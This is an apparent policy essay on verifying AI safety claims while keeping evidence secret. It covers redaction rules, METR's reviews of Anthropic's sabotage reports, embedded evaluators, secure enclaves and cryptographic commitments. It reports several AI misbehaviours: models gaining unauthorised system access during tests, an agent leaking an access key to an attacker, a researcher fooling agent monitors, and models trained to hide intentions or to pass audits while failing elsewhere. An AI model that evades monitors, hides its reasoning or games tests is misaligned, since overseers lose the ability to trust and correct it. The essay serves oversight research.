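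The developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a developer removes a paragraph about prompts that got past its model's safeguards. It could write, "Paragraph removed for public safety. It describes a successful way around the safeguards." Readers would know that the safeguards had failed at least once. If the developer wrote only "removed for public safety", readers would know the reason for the removal but almost nothing about what was missing.

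The law does not require anyone outside the company to check redactions before publication. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect a violation, and the best source of a tip would be an employee. The law protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but it probably doesn't protect an outside reviewer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

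The law also requires only summaries. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to describe or justify the omission. The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk limits how much a developer can leave out, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

California also collects some evidence privately. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot request them under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, without naming companies, but it does not have to publish a similar report on these summaries.

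New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes a redaction rule that closely matches California's, with the same grounds, duty to explain and five-year period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must explain redactions only where possible.

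The first version of New York's RAISE Act gave outsiders more access. Large developers had to show the attorney general and the state's homeland security division their safety protocols without redactions. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced the whole article, and the New York State Senate's list of sections in the new text has no heading for audits. The original duties are a better model for an AI certifier because they let someone outside the company read the text it redacted.

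European law puts more of the duty of secrecy on the officials who receive the evidence. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need, much as the IAEA must. Developers of the riskiest models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their risk reports without redactions, except any that national security law requires. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial details. The code may therefore let European officials read much more than Californian officials do, without giving the public much more to read.

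### Four tests for a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report and on the passages it planned to remove. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and applied four tests to the redactions.

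| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Do the public reasons for removing them hold up? | Yes, because the passages were commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model |
| Balance | Did Anthropic weigh its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in openness? | Yes, because publication would have brought little benefit or done harm |
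| Materiality | Did any of the removed passages matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, on two subjects |

METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, though the company could still have left things out when it wrote the report.

The first material redaction removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the computation a model would have needed to perform as well without improvements in algorithms. The estimate mattered because Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. As a hypothetical example, a threefold increase would support that argument, while a hundredfold increase would make it hard to believe. The second material redaction removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

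METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate and details of the differences, but recommended that it summarise them. The published report then stated that METR had received the estimate and some of the details.

A redaction can therefore be justified even though it removes something readers need to judge the conclusion. The justification does not make the conclusion more certain, and readers have to rely on the reviewer's judgment. In this case they also had to rely on Anthropic, because METR could not directly verify the estimate. A certifier could reduce this problem by publishing a range, such as "less than ten times", which would let outside scientists examine the argument without giving competitors the exact figure.

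METR defined a redaction as material only if it mattered to one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. In practice, it also reported redactions that helped persuade it to agree. A certifier's rules should require reporting both kinds, because the most important unpublished evidence in a decision to lift a ban may be what convinced the reviewers.

METR learned more from questioning Anthropic than from reading the redacted passages. It sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that silently reduced a dangerous ability. Another was that it had not penalised the model for mentioning deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR published the checklist without Anthropic's answers, but an outside researcher could still notice if an important assumption was missing.

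Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. This mattered because a model penalised in training for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Publishing every redacted passage might not have exposed the mistake, because Anthropic itself had misunderstood its model.

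METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It conducted only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. For many other claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. A certifier with legal powers could choose whom to interview and penalise false answers.

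Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two had a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes to it. The report itself changed a good deal. METR's earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor problems. Readers saw only the published review's list of three significant and nine minor problems, which was shorter partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original ones.

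METR improved on this when Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised reports and recommended that people read the first. A certifier should also publish a separate review of the original report, because a company's first attempt shows how well it understood the risk before anyone corrected it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four tests to five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have included operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of this changed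 METR's conclusion, but only someone who had read the redacted text could have corrected the labels.

### Evidence that was never in the report

A company can withhold important evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had no redactions to comment on but noted that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

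The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

METR saw the survey questions and found several problems. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, which is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might have encouraged cautious staff to play down what the model could do.

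Five of the 16 had first given an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that all five had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial survey answers in another document, but the wording of the options was private. Without the wording, readers could not have known how little the reassuring result meant. Publishing the questionnaire would hardly have helped a competitor or an attacker, so it is a good example of evidence that a company should publish in full.

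METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests on the model, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

If a ban prevented anyone from using a system, a certifier could not rely on months of public use to make up for weak evidence. The certifier would have to reject an inadequate report even if it suspected that the conclusion was right.

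The Opus 4.6 sabotage review had also depended on unpublished correspondence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or softened some criticisms as a result. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that a basic human check had found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. METR published this explanation, so readers could see that the scan was incomplete and why METR worried less about it.

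Anthropic also admitted to METR that its method was flawed in one experiment, which tested how well the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR. But the flaws also made METR slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report might contain unnoticed mistakes.

A rule about redactions would not have covered the survey questions, the failed scans or the flawed experiment, because the report never included them. A certifier should therefore publish a list of everything it relied on outside the company's public report, as the NRC's staff had to do for their secret documents on Diablo Canyon. It should apply the four tests to each item.

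Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review of the automation section, but did not. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the whole text has a reason to soften it. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets without giving them a general veto.

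### One report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

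Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

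A company could therefore stop METR from publishing a fact but not a judgment. Suppose a company's monitors missed 30% of simulated attacks. The company could keep that figure secret, but METR could still write that it found the industry's monitoring weak. An AI certifier should follow the same rule, because companies have a legitimate interest in protecting secrets but not in controlling what others conclude from them.

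Near the start of the report, METR printed a "redaction summary statement" saying that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR would have had to qualify this statement if an important redaction had gone unmentioned, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts. Readers can therefore learn whether they are missing something important without learning what it is. When METR and Redwood later reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, they could not independently give the public this assurance.

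The statement depends on what METR considers important, which METR acknowledged was subjective. It said that it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it did not flag some interesting supporting details the companies had removed.

METR also made compromises in what it chose to write. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons may be reasonable in a study of the whole industry, but a certifier could not do so for long, because a company whose application failed would want to know why a rival's had passed.

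The most serious weakness was that any company could leave the study before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Suppose six companies join a similar study, and the two with the weakest safeguards leave after reading their private reports. The public would read only about the other four and get too favourable an impression of the industry. METR did not report any departures in 2026, but under these terms it would not have reported one if it had happened.

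METR offered this option because it needs good relations with the companies, which provide the model access and computing credits its work requires. It does not accept payment for risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but a company that disliked a report could refuse to take part in the next one. METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits helps readers judge them.

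Companies can also decide not to have a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not, according to the blogger thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

A certifier would have more leverage than METR because a ban would stay in place if a company refused to cooperate, so it would not need to let companies withdraw silently. It should announce each application when it arrives and record any withdrawal, along with the stage the review had reached. Otherwise a company could withdraw whenever a review went badly, make small changes and apply again as if for the first time. A company might withdraw for innocent reasons, such as running out of money, so the notice of withdrawal should include the company's explanation.

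### The reviewer as a leak risk

Companies reasonably fear that reviewers will leak what they learn. METR has published an outline of its precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and can run it or read its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also checks the backgrounds of new employees and trains them with mock questioning.

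Some of the rules cover leaks that most people would not expect. A meeting title may appear on a screen outside the room. An employee who bets on a prediction market may reveal private knowledge. Even an employee who truthfully says "no, we don't have access to that model" can leak information, because people will notice when the employee refuses to answer the same question about another model.

These rules also make reviewers less useful to the public. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information. If a company made a misleading public claim about its model, a METR researcher who knew the claim was misleading might have to stay silent, as Amano did when he could not fully correct the story about Parchin. A certifier's reviewers should have an official way to report a misleading claim, so that the certifier can demand a correction without revealing confidential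 information.

METR itself had two security failures in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information got out. METR (2026) described both at the end of August.

In March a researcher ran an app on a personal cloud server, and a bug silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the app and asked an AI agent running on it for the password-like key that METR used to access public models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice immediately because its own tests use so much computing and because nobody was paying a bill that would have shown the problem. The researcher had no access to secret models or data, so the damage was limited to the lost credits.

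The second incident was more worrying for companies that share secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally made one of its databases searchable through a public website. The database was not supposed to hold sensitive material, but someone had mistakenly put results from sensitive models in it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

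METR investigated both incidents with an outside security company, so readers do not have to rely entirely on its own staff. It has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and improved its monitoring. It also showed the account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes.

In the May incident, METR had strict rules for sensitive data, but they could not protect a document that someone had stored in the wrong place. A certifier would be a more tempting target than METR, since it might hold training methods, security flaws and hazardous research from every company that applied.

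The safest precaution is to hold fewer copies of the evidence. If ten expert groups each keep a copy, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one copy leaks that year. If the groups instead read a single copy in one secure room, the certifier has one store to protect, although any reader could still remember and repeat what they saw.

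The company could host that room, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood, but it would then control the equipment and might be able to see which files interested the reviewers. The certifier could instead run the room itself, using computers with no internet connection. For some tests, protected chips known as secure enclaves may let reviewers avoid handling the secret at all. The certifier should delete material it no longer needs, but keep a sealed copy of whatever its decision relied on in case a court or a later inquiry has to examine it.

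### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or longer instead of judging a finished document. A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher had access to internal systems and tested the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately from the Frontier Risk Report, which discussed some of the project's findings.

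The researcher acted in place of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could normally read a model's reasoning, but they could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had seen the notes, and that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. A public summary would have been alarming if it included only the researcher's success, and too reassuring if it included only METR's view of current models.

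Someone who only read Anthropic's risk report could not have run this test. An embedded evaluator can also see the work that a company leaves out of its report. Suppose a company tests whether its model obeys a shutdown command. The model fails nine times, and the company changes the test after each failure until the model passes. The report might accurately describe the tenth test and omit the first nine. An embedded evaluator would know to ask whether the company had fixed the model or only made the test easier.

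Outside investigators have also come in after something went wrong. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR. An evaluator who is already there may be able to watch an incident unfold instead of having to reconstruct it later from whatever records survive.

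According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The usefulness of these pledges depends on the terms of access. An evaluator who could enter the building but not read the training records would add little to an ordinary review. If evaluators needed the company's permission to publish, the public might see none of their findings.

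A certifier that relied on embedded evaluators should publish the terms of their work before they start. The terms should list the systems and records the evaluators can use and guarantee that they can talk to employees without a manager present. Anthropic let METR contact employees privately in 2025, but METR had time for only one interview. An evaluator who stayed for six months could speak to dozens of employees. The terms should also set dates for public reports, so that a missing report would be obvious.

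The company would need a way to remove an evaluator who broke the security rules. To keep the company from using this power to remove critics, the certifier should announce every removal and send a replacement with the same access. The certifier could also rotate evaluators every few months, before they came to share the company's assumptions, and have a colleague who had never worked there check their findings.

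## Testing a model while the model and the test both stay secret

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions only by reading what the company had removed, so Anthropic had to trust METR not to leak it. A certifier can avoid this problem if it only needs to know how a model answers a fixed set of questions. A protected computer can hold both the model and the questions, run the test and release the result without showing either side the other's secret.

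The company wants to protect the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the testers want to protect their questions. A company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. This can also happen by accident, when test questions end up in the huge collections of text that companies train models on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

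Testers usually have to send their questions to the company's own servers and rely on its promise not to keep them. The company could give them the model's weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no company that has done so for an advanced model just to keep a test secret.

### What a secure enclave guarantees

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that neither the machine's operator nor someone who removes the memory can read it. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

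Encryption does not protect the test questions if the software inside the enclave sends them to the company, so the testers first check what software is running. They do this through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the software. As the software loads, the chip calculates a hash of each layer, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of that layer. The chip signs the hashes using a unique secret that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check the signature. The testers compare the signed hashes with those of the software they agreed to, and send their questions only if every hash matches.

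A matching hash is useful only if somebody has read the software and knows what it does. Ideally, anyone can download the source code, build the program and get the same hash, which programmers call a reproducible build. If the enclave's operator substituted a different program, one honest person could expose the change by rebuilding the published version.

The testers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps some of the lowest layers of software private. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to defeat the protection. That may be true of deliberate cheating, but enclaves also have unintended flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on enclaves. A certifier should therefore check for newly discovered flaws before each test and use only chips with the latest fixes.

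### The Gemini test, step by step

Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of this kind on a company's secret model with another organisation's secret questions. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) acted as the tester, and the enclave ran PySyft, an OpenMined program that manages the exchange.

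The general procedure has six steps:

1. The company gathers its model's weights and the code that runs the model. The testers gather their questions and any scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks the hashes.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its secret, so that the other can write code that works with it.
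5. Both sides upload their real secrets and code. Each reads the other's code, apart from any hidden trade secrets, and decides whether to approve it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The fifth step is the hardest, because each side has to approve code it cannot fully read. PySyft handles this by breaking the hidden code down into basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A separate program checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The testers then know that the hidden code cannot transmit their questions, without learning how the model works.

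In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them themselves. This let people assess answers that a program might have scored wrongly, but the answers left the enclave. If a model had explained how to make a pathogen, the testers would have had a dangerous document to protect. A certifier could reduce this risk by having a program score the most hazardous answers inside the enclave and release only the totals, but then nobody could check whether it had scored those answers correctly.

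Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. This approach could help a certifier persuade foreign governments, because their institutes could choose their own tests without receiving the model. The company's home government could still prohibit such tests, as the Trump administration did when it blocked early access for Britain's institute.

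### Where the testers still relied on Google

The Gemini test did not have the full protection that the six steps describe. Google's code used some private functions that were not on the approved list, and rewriting them would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knew and accepted this, but could not inspect all the code that handled its questions.

The enclave's operating system was also not fully reproducible. Its source code is public, and an outside body has validated the process for building it. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can produce an identical copy and compare the hashes.

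The third weakness was that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, while Google also owned the model and ran the cloud computer. The argument about collusion is less reassuring here because it depends on the cloud company being a separate party with little reason to help the model's owner. There is no sign that Google cheated, and the paper openly describes all three weaknesses, though half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. A certifier should still rent the computer from a company with no stake in the result and have someone other than the applicant verify the attestation.

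Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model by 2026 standards, and the test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips, and the connections between them have to be encrypted too. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next. Hardware may limit which companies can take part. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) noted that not all AI chips fully supported this kind of protection.

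The paper reports no scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how safe the model was. According to Trask and colleagues, the main delays came from legal agreements and code review rather than computing. A certifier could shorten both by publishing a standard contract and approving common software in advance.

### The 2025 prototype and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, had built an earlier prototype with a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 questions from each of three public tests in an Amazon enclave. Amazon's enclave could not use a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI, so the model ran on ordinary processors in a compressed form. The table compares it with two versions that ran without an enclave. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

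| Measurement | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model on similar processors | Full model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave version's cost as 21.7 times the graphics chip's, but this figure matches the processors without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave version cost about 48 times as much. Either way, using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip caused most of the extra cost and nearly all of the delay. The H100 chip in the Gemini test supports enclaves directly, and Trask and colleagues, citing the chip's maker, Nvidia, put the extra computing at less than 5%. If Nvidia is right, computing costs should not stop a certifier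 from using this method, at least for models that fit on one chip.

Compression is a bigger concern for a certifier because the compressed model gave fewer correct answers, so it might also fail at a dangerous task that the full model could do. The prototype can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two behave alike. A certifier should test the version that the company plans to release.

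After a test, the prototype's enclave signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, questions and test code, and publishes it in a public log. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave can sign a statement that the answer came from the model that passed. The Gemini paper does not describe this feature, which would stop a company from getting one model approved and quietly selling another. But every update would change the hash, so the certifier would have to decide which updates needed a new test.

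Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on one they trust. This could help convince a rival state that distrusts American chips. But the company would have to load its secrets onto every chip, and a flaw in any of them could leak the model. An American laboratory would probably refuse to put its most valuable model on a Chinese chip, and its government would probably forbid it.

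### Zero-knowledge proofs and nuclear warheads

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

Suppose a host has two bags of 40 marbles and wants to prove to an inspector that they hold the same number, without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, the host picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. She does not look inside the last pair, which has 3,127 marbles in each bucket. The host empties one bag into each of these two buckets, and the inspector counts 3,167 marbles in both, so she concludes that the bags held the same number. Because she never knew the starting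 number, she can learn almost nothing from the total about how many marbles each bag held.

A host whose bags held 40 and 35 marbles could cheat by putting five extra marbles in one bucket. This would work only if the inspector left that pair until last, a one in ten chance. If they ran the procedure three times, the host would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting away with it every time.

Glaser and colleagues wanted to use this method to check warheads before a country dismantled them. Inspectors need to know that each item is a real warhead, but its design is secret. A beam of neutrons fired through a warhead would produce an image of the inside, much like an X-ray. In the full version of the scheme, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), the host first loads the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. The two images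 cancel out. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, every detector should then show the count it would have recorded with nothing in the beam. If the host has removed some plutonium, some of the counts will be wrong.

The host could try to fool the inspector by loading one set of detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. To prevent this, a reference warhead and the item under inspection both go through the test, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors to use on each. A cheating host has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in each round. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Glaser (2015) gives it as 95%.

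The scheme's inventors tested it in computer simulations, including one in which the host had removed 800 grams of plutonium. A team that included Glaser and Goldston later tried it on metal cubes, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

Earlier proposals relied on "information barriers", which measure a warhead's secret details electronically but show the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector has to worry that the host has tampered with the machine, and the host has to worry that the machine is leaking secrets. In the zero-knowledge scheme, nobody measures the secret image. An AI enclave is more like an information barrier because the machine contains the whole secret.

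The warhead test proves only that an item matches the reference, so if the reference is fake, matching fakes will pass. In one solution that Princeton University describes, the inspector chooses some of the items from missiles already in service. At least some of those should carry real warheads, so if all the items match, all are real. An AI certifier could similarly confirm that a company was running the approved model, but it has no known safe model to use as a reference.

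### How a model can pass a proven test and then fail

A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its secret model reached a certain score on a test. Nobody would have to trust a chip's manufacturer, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) concludes that such proofs still take too much computing to be practical for large language models.

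Cheaper computing would also not stop a company from honestly proving the score of a model designed to misbehave everywhere outside the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is possible, using the example of an insurer that saves money by rejecting valid claims. An auditor gives the insurer 1,000 past claims and requires its model to decide at least 95% of them correctly.

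The insurer trains its model on the auditor's claims, each labelled with the right decision. It also adds many slightly altered copies of each claim, all marked "reject". The model learns to decide the auditor's claims correctly and reject almost everything else. Because the insurer used the approved training method, even a proof of how it trained the model would reveal nothing wrong. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind.

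Standard statistical checks can miss odd training data. Luck and colleagues got past them by adding extra copies of the auditor's data to the training set, which made the two sets look alike. Of the nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, usually because they did not stop a company from seeing the test before it finalised its model. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than chatbots, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, but letting a company see the test too early is a mistake whatever the type of model.

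In one solution, the company must first publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, a code that prevents it from switching models later. The auditor then chooses the test questions at random. Because the company can't prepare for these questions, a good score should reflect how the model handles other questions of the same kind.

Asking more questions makes the result more precise. Suppose the certifier wants a model that is wrong no more than 5% of the time. Under Luck and colleagues' formula, the certifier can pass any model that gets up to 7% of 10,000 random questions wrong. The chance of failing a model that meets the 5% standard is then less than one in 1,000, and so is the chance of passing a model that is wrong more than 9% of the time. Lowering that 9% to 7% would take 40,000 questions.

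In Luck and colleagues' solution, the company sees the questions during the proof, so the certifier needs new ones for the next test. An enclave can keep the questions secret even after the test, which makes it more useful when they take a lot of work to write. Experts might need months to write a few hundred good questions about pathogens. Even with an enclave, the certifier should record the model's hash before choosing the questions, in case some have leaked.

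### Fixing the contents of a secret file

The same kind of commitment can protect the certifier's own records. When a document arrives, the certifier adds a long random number to it, calculates a hash of both and publishes the hash. Outsiders cannot work out the document's contents from the hash. If the certifier later shows the document and the random number to a judge or a cleared reviewer, that person can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document has not changed since the hash was published.

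The random number is needed because some documents are easy to guess. Without it, if a document contained only the word "passed" or "failed", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind, designed for secret court orders in the United States. Judges can order a technology company to hand over a suspect's data and keep the order secret so that the suspect does not find out. The secrecy is supposed to be temporary, but courts often forget to end it. Secrecy can also hide abuse. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

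Under the proposed system, a judge who issued a secret order would post a commitment to it and the date its secrecy ended in a public log that nobody could edit. The public could not read the order, but would know that it existed and when to ask for it. Investigators who requested data from a company would post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matched a judge's order. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge. Stephen Smith, the judge whose writings inspired the design, called it a "proof of concept" in a news article from MIT CSAIL (2018).

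The system could also produce national statistics without revealing any court's figures. A judge who had issued seven orders would split that number into 12 random-looking shares and send one to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts could together calculate the national total, but no single court could work out the judge's number. AI companies could use a similar method to publish an industry total for serious incidents, even if no company would disclose its own count.

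An AI certifier could post a commitment to every item in its file, along with the date, the type of evidence, the reason for secrecy, and a date for reconsidering that reason. If the Joint Commission had done this with its secret decisions on Iran, the public would have known before sanctions ended that unpublished decisions existed. The certifier could also require companies to post a commitment to each test plan before running the test. A company that changed a shutdown test nine times until its model passed would have ten commitments in the log, and reviewers could ask to see all ten plans.

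Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make people record what they do. If investigators and a company agreed to exchange data secretly, they could post nothing to the log. As a safeguard, they propose that a judge check the log when someone tries to use the data as evidence in court. An AI law could similarly prohibit the certifier from relying on anything that had no commitment in the log before a fixed deadline, and let a court cancel an approval that broke this rule. This rule would also cover intelligence that officials gave the certifier in a private briefing.

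Even a commitment can reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet area, news that a judge had issued a surveillance order could alert a criminal gang. If a certifier posted a new "security finding" the day after it tested a power company's AI system, attackers might guess where to look. The certifier could make this harder by posting commitments in weekly batches.

### A spot check of 200 documents

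A commitment shows that nobody has changed a document, but the document could have been false from the start. Inspectors could try to catch this by opening a random sample of documents and checking each one against original records or repeating the test it describes.

Suppose a company has committed to 200 documents, of which ten are false, and inspectors open 30. The chance that they find at least one false document is:

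1 − C(190, 30) / C(200, 30) ≈ 0.81, or 81%

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all 30 documents come from the 190 true ones. For any file, the chance of opening at least one false document is 1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n), where N is the number of documents, f is the number of false ones and n is the number the inspectors open.

Inspectors would have to open 51 documents to raise the chance of finding a false document to 95%. If only one document is false, opening 30 gives them a 15% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore a good way to detect widespread dishonesty, but they can easily miss a single crucial lie. The certifier should always check the documents that could decide the case on their own, such as the results of the final shutdown test, and use random checks for the rest.

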